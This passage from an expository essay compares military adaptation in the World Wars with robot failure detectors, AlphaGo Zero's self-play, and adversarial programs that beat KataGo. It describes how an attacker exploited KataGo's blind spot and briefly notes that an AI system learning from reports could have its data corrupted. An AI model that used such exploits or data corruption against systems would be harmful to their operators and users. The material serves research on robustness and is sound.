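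But the distance was a poor guide to how well the robot performed. The best policy moved an average of 49 grams of rice in 45 seconds and the next best moved 41 grams, but their distances were similar. The distance also jumped when the robot stopped suddenly and shook its camera. A large distance shows that a situation is unusual, but some unusual situations are harmless.

### When models agree on the wrong action

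Another approach is to train several models on the same demonstrations and treat disagreement between them as a sign of trouble. Ahmed and Begum (2026) tested this in *TAIL-Safe* with five versions of a policy that picked up candy. The versions differed only in the random numbers used in training.

Ahmed and Begum found that the five versions disagreed more at an unsafe moment than at a safe one in 52.5 percent of comparisons, close to the 50 percent expected from random scores. When the robot was about to fail, the versions tended to choose the same wrong action.

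These failures happened under fairly familiar conditions, so disagreement between models might be a better warning sign after a larger change. But agreement between models trained on the same record is weak evidence that an action is safe. Moltke's identically trained staff officers would have been a poor check on each other for the same reason.

### Failure detectors for robots

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes a common design for detectors that monitor a robot while it works. The detector scores how far the robot's recent observations and actions depart from normal, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using successful runs, so they don't need examples of failures, which can be dangerous to produce and could never cover everything that might go wrong.

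A detector that reacts to novelty alone will interrupt a robot that is handling the new conditions well. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) therefore introduces FIPER, which raises an alarm only when two scores are both high over a short period.

FIPER's first score measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. A network with fixed random parameters turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers for observations from successful runs, and it makes larger errors on unfamiliar observations. The other score measures how scattered the policy's proposed movements are. It rises when the proposals go in many different directions, but stays low when they form clear groups, such as some passing an obstacle on the left and the rest on the right.

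In five simulated and real tasks, FIPER caught 92 percent of failures, on average after 30 percent of the time allowed for the task. But it also flagged 35 percent of successful runs. With a stricter threshold, it caught 72 percent of failures and flagged 16 percent of successful runs.

Römer and colleagues proved that the stricter version of FIPER rarely interrupts a successful run under the conditions they used to set the threshold. The proof doesn't cover successful runs under new conditions, though their tests included some. It also doesn't limit how many failures FIPER misses, because proving such a limit would require data on failures.

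*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) describes another way to deal with harmless novelty. Its system, FIDeL, compares each camera image with demonstrations at the same stage of the task and marks the areas that look different. A vision-language model then assesses whether the difference matters, using a normal image and a description of the task. The robot should stop for a dropped soldering iron, for example, but not for a person walking past in the background.

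This filter reduces false alarms but also dismisses a few real failures. FIDeL can also miss a mistake that looks normal in each individual image, such as pressing the right buttons in the wrong order.

Ahmed and Begum's own detector, TAIL-Safe, learns from failures they produce in a simulated copy of the robot's workspace. They ran each task about 500 times with disturbances such as moved or rotated objects, and the robot failed about 40 percent of the time. From these runs, a network learned to predict how bad the worst moment still to come would be, judging by whether the target object was visible, recognizable and easy to grasp. TAIL-Safe gave an average of 0.41 seconds' warning, which is enough time for a robot that takes 20 commands a second to correct its movement, but not for a person to take over.

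| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms | What the rates count |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, looser threshold | 92% | 35% | Whole runs |
| FIPER, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% | Whole runs |
| FIDeL | 86% | 25% | Single observations |
| TAIL-Safe | 99% | 2% | Single moments |

TAIL-Safe has the best rates partly because Ahmed and Begum tested it on the same kinds of changes it was trained on. The rates hold only if objects are within 5 centimeters and 30 degrees of their usual positions. Beyond those limits, the detector itself receives unfamiliar images and becomes unreliable. In the published abstract, Ahmed and Begum describe success as guaranteed from any state the detector classifies as safe, but in the full paper they claim only empirical assurance.

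### Stopping at the first disagreement

Disagreement between models is more useful if engineers deliberately choose models that differ in the new conditions. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang develop a method based on this idea. The simplest version is for policies that always act the same way in the same situation:

1. Collect demonstrations under the old conditions, and keep every candidate policy that matches all the recorded actions.
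2. Choose one of the remaining policies to act.
3. Collect recordings of the expert under the new conditions. They must show the situations the expert met, but not the actions. Use them to choose a small group of the remaining policies as checkers.
4. Run the chosen policy, and stop as soon as any checker would act differently.

The two driving policies described earlier differ only on ice. If one drives and the other checks its decisions, the car stops at the first icy spot where they disagree, before acting on a guess that the recordings can't support.

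If every remaining policy served as a checker, the car might stop constantly even on dry roads, because some policy would disagree wherever the recordings have a small gap. A small group of checkers is enough. Suppose we draw 20 policies at random from the same pool, and one of them is the expert's. The chance that the expert's policy disagrees with the driving policy before all the others do is at most 1 in 20, so the other 19 will stop the car too late on at most 5 percent of trips.

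Nobody knows which of the remaining policies is the expert's, and the expert's policy isn't a random draw. Goel and colleagues solve this by treating the choice of checkers as a game against an opponent who picks the policy that is hardest to catch. They prove that some way of choosing checkers does equally well against every remaining policy on the recorded trips.

The method is guaranteed to stop rarely under the old conditions and, under the new ones, to do nearly as well as the expert until it stops. With equal numbers of recordings from the old and new conditions, quadrupling both roughly halves the upper limits on how often it stops and how much worse than the expert it does. Longer trips don't weaken these guarantees, under assumptions much like those in Foster and colleagues' analysis of behavior cloning.

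Neither guarantee limits how often the method stops under the new conditions, so a policy that stopped at the first sign of snow would satisfy both. Stopping can also be dangerous, as when a car stops in a traffic lane. Goel and colleagues therefore analyze another version in which the expert takes over after the stop, and they limit the extra loss over the whole trip. With that limit, the policy can't often hand over control when it is already too late for the expert to recover.

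Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on a simulated moon lander. The policy learned from 30 landings without wind. The researchers also had 30 recordings of the expert landing in wind, without the control inputs, and chose three checkers that disagreed strongly with the policy on those recordings. With a suitable threshold for total disagreement, the lander almost never handed over control in still air but often did in wind, where the handovers improved its performance. The test used the same wind as the recordings, so it doesn't show how the method would handle an unexpected change.

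The method requires recordings of an expert, so it only works for conditions that somebody has already handled well. A car company could use it before its first winter in a new city, because local drivers have filmed their trips through snow. The French army had reports from Poland in 1939, but none described an army stopping a German armored breakthrough.

### Why most alarms can be false

As with the sepsis alerts, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a robot packs 1,000 boxes and would fail on 20 of them. If FIPER's rates stayed the same, its looser threshold would catch about 18 of the failures but also flag 343 of the 980 successes, so only 5 percent of its alarms would be correct. The table compares the looser threshold with the stricter one and with a hypothetical detector that catches 99 percent of failures and flags 1 percent of successes.

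| Detector | Failures per 1,000 boxes | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, looser threshold | 20 | 18 | 343 | 5% |
| FIPER, stricter threshold | 20 | 14 | 157 | 8% |
| Invented detector | 20 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Invented detector | 1 | 1 | 10 | 9% |

The invented detector is just as accurate in the last row as in the row above, but most of its alarms there are false because failures are rarer. Surprise attacks are rarer still. If one came every 10,000 days (about 27 years), a warning system with the same accuracy would probably detect it but would also raise about 100 false alarms in that time, or nearly four a year.

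Alarms that are usually false can still be worth acting on if the response is cheap. Suppose each failed box costs $50 and a check after an alarm prevents the failure. At $1 per check, FIPER's looser threshold would lead to 361 checks, which would cost $361 and prevent about $900 of losses. At $5 per check, they would cost about $1,800, twice what they saved. Staff who have found nothing wrong hundreds of times may stop checking carefully.

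The same reasoning supports General Elazar's decision to reinforce the Golan in 1973, since moving tanks was much cheaper than mobilizing the reserves.

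## Which ways of adapting worked

People who know that conditions have changed still have to find out what works now. In the First World War, the German army gathered reports from soldiers already fighting under the new conditions. In 1942 the US Navy could copy an ally that had fought the same enemy for more than two years. The program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. All three methods worked, but each needed something that is often missing.

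### How German units shared lessons on the Somme

In the summer of 1916, British and French armies attacked near the river Somme. The British alone fired more than 1.6 million shells before and during the first assault. Erich von Falkenhayn, the German chief of staff, insisted on holding the front trench, and the high command removed some commanders who failed to retake a lost trench. *The Dynamics of Doctrine* (Lupfer, 1981) describes how this policy crowded German soldiers into the area that Allied guns could hit most easily.

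German units wrote lessons reports after battles. In January 1916 the high command forbade them to exchange these reports without its approval, but historian Robert Foley's *horizontal military innovation and lessons reports* (Defence-in-Depth, 2015) describes how the rule broke down on the Somme. At the height of the battle, a division lasted two weeks at most before another had to replace it. About three-quarters of the German divisions on the Western Front fought there, many two or three times. Exhausted divisions moved to quiet sectors and gave their reports directly to neighboring units, which wanted to prepare for their own turn. The reports spread faster without having to pass through the high command.

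They also contradicted each other. *The Introduction of New German Defensive Tactics in 1916-1917* (Cowan, 2019) describes soldiers who left their trenches and scattered among shell holes, where Allied gunners had trouble finding them. Most units thought this saved lives, but others complained that it made it harder to work with their own artillery and neighboring units. Two German armies on the Somme also disagreed about who should control the heavy guns, although a newly arrived division needed a single answer.

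Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff took over the high command at the end of August. Ludendorff toured the front and asked for accurate reports, "not a favorable report made to order." The staff officers in charge of a new manual had little combat experience, so the high command called in Maximilian von Höhn, a general whose division was fighting on the Somme.

The manual came out on December 1. It told commanders to hold the front thinly, let the attackers advance until their artillery could no longer help them, and then counterattack. The commander of the front battalion took charge of any reinforcements, even if their own commander outranked him, and didn't need permission to counterattack. Cowan shows that most of this was already common practice on the Somme. The manual mainly settled the disagreements.

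### From a manual to a retrained army

Two weeks later, French troops attacked at Verdun, and the German commanders had left their reserves too far back to counterattack in time. The high command removed two generals. In February and March 1917 it opened schools for senior commanders and staff officers, while the field armies ran their own courses for junior officers and sergeants. Specialized assault troops taught their methods to ordinary infantry. The army also changed its equipment and organization to suit the doctrine, for example by giving each infantry company light machine guns.

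On April 9, 1917, the British attacked near Arras and took their first objectives. The German Sixth Army had applied the new doctrine halfheartedly, and its reserves were again too far back. Ludendorff sent Colonel Fritz von Lossberg to reorganize the defense, even though Lossberg had criticized the manual for letting troops leave the front trenches too easily. When the British attacked again on April 14, their leading battalions in one sector lost two-thirds of their men and were back where they had started within two and a half hours.

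The same German army did much better five days later, once it applied the doctrine properly. But the two attacks weren't equal, because the British had bombarded the Germans for almost three weeks before the first one.

Some soldiers also received conflicting instructions. In January the high command had circulated a report from the Somme that called for defenders to resist to the death if necessary, and new infantry regulations in February required squads to hold out to the last man. A squad leader under fire couldn't follow both sets of instructions, though Lupfer may be right to treat the January report as a sign that Ludendorff tolerated criticism. Cowan concludes that the army applied its doctrine less evenly than its reputation suggests.

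### What better tactics couldn't fix

The German defense depended on attackers advancing too far. In September 1917 the British stopped doing this. They advanced a mile at most, stayed within range of their own artillery, dug in and waited for the German counterattack.

The German command packed more men into the front line on September 30, lost another battle on October 4, and went back to a thin front line on October 7. Germany's official history presented these changes as proof of flexibility, and Lupfer largely agrees. The historian Jonathan Boff disputes this in Defence-in-Depth's *when learning goes bad* (2017). The orders changed within days, faster than many soldiers could adapt. One division that spent 67 straight days at the front pointed out that new instructions were of little use to troops who had no chance to train. Boff also argues that the army was running short of good replacements,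 which it could not fix by rearranging its trenches.

The official history was itself a flawed record, because the former General Staff officers who wrote it shifted blame away from the General Staff. The Modern War Institute describes a similar British case. Before 1914, the British officer John Headlam helped block the use of artillery from hidden positions. In August 1914 he ordered two batteries back into the open, and the British lost the battle. Headlam later wrote the artillery's official history, in which he said only that firing from hidden positions had been impractical before the war. Anyone who relied on either history would have accepted its excuses along with its facts.

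In the winter of 1917–18 the German army retrained again, this time to attack. On March 21, 1918, it captured about 140 square miles in a day, while the Allies had needed 140 days to take 98 square miles on the Somme. Each side lost nearly 40,000 men. But German guns and supplies couldn't keep up with the advance, and the Allies had more reserves. By August the German army was exhausted.

*Introduction* (Philpott and Boff, 2019), an overview of how the armies of the First World War changed, argues that all of them adapted quickly. Each side's improvements led the other to find countermeasures, which helped keep the war deadlocked, so an army can learn a great deal without getting closer to winning.

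### The US Navy and the British example

The British troops who gave way in March 1918 were using a defensive system based on captured German documents. The army had copied the German layout but not the training, command structure or emphasis on counterattacks. The documents were a poor substitute for advice from people who had used the system.

The US Navy had such advice in 1942. On January 13, five German submarines, or U-boats, began attacking merchant ships off the American coast. Britain had been fighting U-boats since 1939, and by the end of 1940 it had relearned that ships were safer in a *convoy*, a group that sails together with escorts, than alone, even when the escorts were few. A convoy of 30 ships is only slightly easier to find than a single ship, so submarines come across targets much less often when ships sail together than when they sail separately.

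*Beating Drumbeat* (Miller, Jappert and Jackson, 2023) reports that U-boats sank 585 ships in American waters from January to July, while Germany lost six U-boats. Both numbers come from the memoirs of Karl Dönitz, the German submarine commander, who seldom had more than eight boats there at a time.

The Royal Navy gave the Americans nearly everything it knew about fighting submarines. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Navy, quickly accepted its advice to set up a center for tracking U-boats. The Navy took much longer to adopt convoys. When King asked the commanders responsible for coastal waters, they advised against convoys because they believed a weakly protected convoy was in more danger than scattered ships. British experience had already shown the opposite. The tracking center may have been easier to accept because it added to what the Navy already did, while convoys required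 officers to give up a belief.

| Date in 1942 | What changed |
|---|---|
| January 13 | U-boats begin their attacks |
| March | The Navy sets up a unit to study antisubmarine warfare, with civilian scientists |
| April 1 | Ships begin to travel by day and spend the night in protected anchorages |
| May 15 | The Navy creates a section to organize convoys and routes |
| Late August | Linked convoys with ships and aircraft as escorts cover the coast, the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean |

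The Navy also had to reorganize. The Army controlled nearly all land-based bombers, which were the best aircraft for attacking submarines, but its crews had trained to bomb land targets. The two services had argued since the 1920s about who should defend the coast from the air. In 1942 the Navy assigned its escorts and aircraft directly to the regional commands that ran the convoys, and the Army made some of its bombers available.

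The civilian scientists practiced *operations research*, the use of data from real operations to work out which methods succeed. They worked out how to search with radar, and their studies confirmed British reports that escorts did better when they stayed with a convoy. Many naval officers had wanted to send destroyers out to hunt submarines instead. The Navy could have acted on the British reports months earlier, but evidence from its own operations helped change its officers' minds.

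The U-boats adapted too. As convoys spread along the East Coast, the U-boats found unprotected ships in the Gulf of Mexico and sank 41 there in May. When convoys reached the Gulf, Dönitz moved his main effort back to the mid-Atlantic.

### Were too few escorts to blame?

In their 1990 book *Military Misfortunes*, the political scientist Eliot Cohen and the historian John Gooch divide military failures into three kinds: "a failure to learn, a failure to anticipate, and a failure to adapt" (quoted in Sloan 2019). They use the American campaign as a case study of failure to learn, and put much of the blame on how the Navy was organized.

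The main alternative explanation is that the Navy had too few escorts. It was fighting in two oceans, and King gave troopships priority over cargo ships for protection. American shipyards were busy building landing craft, and before the war the Navy had ignored President Roosevelt's suggestion to build small ships for coastal defense. By the end of March, Britain had sent 10 small warships called corvettes and 24 armed trawlers to help.

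Miller and colleagues accept that the shortage was real but doubt that more destroyers would have made much difference early in 1942, because without convoys the ships would have chased false reports. Two other delays support their view. Traveling by day and anchoring at night reduced losses and required few escorts, yet nobody organized it until April. Officials also put off darkening coastal cities, partly to protect tourism, although doing so required no ships. The shortage better explains why full convoys with air cover took until August.

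In a review of Cohen and Gooch's *Military Misfortunes*, Doughty objects that their method starts by identifying the one failure that mattered most, which historians often disagree about. Doughty compares someone using the book's three categories to a pathologist who can choose only between poor health, accident and suicide. The objection fits this case, since "failure to learn" doesn't explain why the Navy adopted one piece of British advice quickly and resisted another.

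The United States could withstand the delay because by July its shipyards were building 2.7 times as much tonnage each month as the U-boats were sinking.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned without human games

The first version of AlphaGo, made by Google's company DeepMind, began by learning to predict the moves in human games, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and never saw a human game. It learned by repeating four steps:

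1. A neural network looks at the board. It gives each possible move $a$ a probability $p_a$ and forecasts the result as a number $v$ between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win.
2. A search program uses the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations. This produces better move probabilities, $\pi_a$.
3. The program plays both sides of a game by choosing moves according to $\pi$. The final result is $z$, either 1 or −1.
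4. Training adjusts the network to bring $p$ closer to $\pi$ and $v$ closer to $z$.

Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, training minimizes

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a.$$

The second term is the same kind of loss that behavior cloning uses. The network still learns by copying, but it copies the results of its own search instead of a person's decisions. The search uses the network, so those results improve as the network does.

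In three days AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. That score exaggerates the benefit of leaving out human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. The researchers therefore trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professional players' moves better than the self-trained program did, but the self-trained program was beating it within a day. After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a strong program whose training had started with human games.

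This was possible partly because the rules of Go never change, every game has a clear winner, and losing does no harm. The designers also added random noise to the search so that the program kept trying moves it had scored low.

Human examples can also be a useful starting point. In 2026, language models that had learned first from human text and then by reinforcement learning solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Mathematics suits this kind of training because a computer can check a formal proof step by step. Learning from people first doesn't limit a system to what people can do, at least where it can check its answers reliably.

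### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

A program that learns by playing against itself can have weaknesses that self-play never exposes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by self-play and is stronger than any human. The new program won more than 97 percent of its games.

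The attacking program lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting it to form a ring of connected stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't detect the threat until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

A sensible player would rarely try to win this way, so KataGo probably met few such positions in its millions of games against itself, which left them out of distribution. Both sides in those games also had the same blind spot, so neither could exploit it.

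In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three remedies and trained a new attacker against each improved program.

| Remedy | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Adding positions from the known attack to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training attackers and defenders | 81% |
| Using a different type of neural network | 78% |

Some remedies worked well against the original attack, but none worked against an opponent that could look for a new attack. The attackers had a large advantage because they could play as often as they liked against a program that had stopped learning. Egypt had a milder version of this advantage in the 1973 war, because it had had six years to study how Israel won in 1967.

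### Why success discourages trying alternatives

An organization may not experiment even when it could do so safely. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes a *competency trap*, in which an organization gets good results from a method, uses it more and becomes better at it. As a result, it never gets enough practice with a superior method to benefit from it.

Suppose an army's usual method scores 10 every time. A new method scores 6 at first, and its score rises by 1 with each use. If the army tries it three times, it gets 6, 7 and 8, and reasonably concludes that the old method is better. But the new method matches the old one on the fifth use and has made up its earlier losses by the ninth. The more skilled an organization is at its usual method, the worse an alternative looks at first. If the army scored 13 with the old method, the new one would need eight uses to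 match it and 15 to make up its losses.

The French general Robert Nivelle made a related mistake. In late 1916 his troops recaptured ground at Verdun by following closely behind an advancing artillery barrage. He then became commander-in-chief and planned to win the war with the same method on a much larger scale, saying "We have the formula." His headquarters ignored reports of the new German defense, and he kept to his plan even after he learned that the Germans had captured a copy. The attack in April 1917 failed disastrously, and mutinies followed in the French army.

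The German army was more willing to learn from outsiders. In the summer of 1916 it captured a pamphlet by a French captain, André Laffargue, on how small groups could attack trenches by going around strongpoints. It translated the pamphlet at once and issued it to units. The French army had circulated Laffargue's ideas only as information, and the British hadn't translated them.

Reinforcement learning can fail in the same way if a program settles on the first method that earns a decent reward. AlphaGo Zero adds noise to its search to guard against this. Commanders can't order random attacks in war as experiments, but they can use exercises to test methods that look worse at first.

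### What each way of adapting needs

| Way of adapting | What it needs | How fast it was | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting lessons and retraining | Honest reports and time away from the fighting | Seven months for the German reform of 1916–17 | Units that stayed at the front in autumn 1917 |
| Copying someone with experience | An expert, and people willing to listen | Over seven months for a full American convoy system | British troops who copied German defenses from documents |
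| Practice | Harmless failures and a reliable score | Three days for AlphaGo Zero | KataGo against an unfamiliar attack |
| Correcting the learner's own mistakes, as in DAgger | An expert who knows the right action | A few rounds in a racing game | Situations where no expert knows the answer |
| Giving a model current information | A reliable source, and a model that uses it | Seconds | Chatbots that dismissed real news |
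| Abstention | A safe place to stop and someone free to help | Immediate | Driverless taxis in the San Francisco blackout |
| Keeping reserves and varied methods | Money and training for things that may never be needed | Hours to days | France in 1940, after it had committed its reserve |

Practice is the strongest of these methods where failure is harmless, as it is in Go or shirt folding but not in a hospital. An army can practice in exercises, but the people who design them have to guess how a real enemy would act.

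Slow feedback rules out some kinds of practice even when they are safe. The AI Clinician's reward depended on whether a patient was alive after 90 days, so a system that waited for those results before each adjustment could make only about four adjustments a year. The Modern War Institute finds that armies often adapt well in combat but struggle to do so in peacetime. One reason is that doctrine may go decades without a real test.

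An opponent who adapts can make even good lessons out of date. Ryan's *Adaptation for a New Geopolitical Era* cites research that new drone technology in the war in Ukraine takes between a week and three months to develop. A reform that took seven months, as the German one did, would span at least two such cycles and perhaps 30. Changing an army's doctrine is a bigger job than improving a drone, but soldiers face the new drones in the meantime.

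An army also can't learn from failures that nobody reports. Ryan, a retired Australian general, describes a 2022 study that found that the Russian army tends to replace or punish people who appear to have failed. Ryan proposes that Russia's opponents encourage this habit and feed its army misleading information. An enemy could attack an AI system that learns from reports in a similar way, by corrupting its data.

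Asking an expert for corrections avoids many of these problems, but there may be no expert to ask, as in France in May 1940. Abstaining doesn't require anyone to know the answer in advance, but someone still has to find it, and in battle or in traffic there may not be enough time.

Keeping several methods available is often the quickest way to adapt, but someone still has to choose among them. Israeli tank crews switched methods in 1973 when they went back to fighting alongside infantry, while the robot with the recycling bin kept pushing instead of trying another method.

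Slow ways of adapting usually work only if something else provides enough time. Shipyards gave the US Navy that time, and reserves gave it to Israel in 1973. The French army of 1940 also found better tactics, but by then it had too few troops left.
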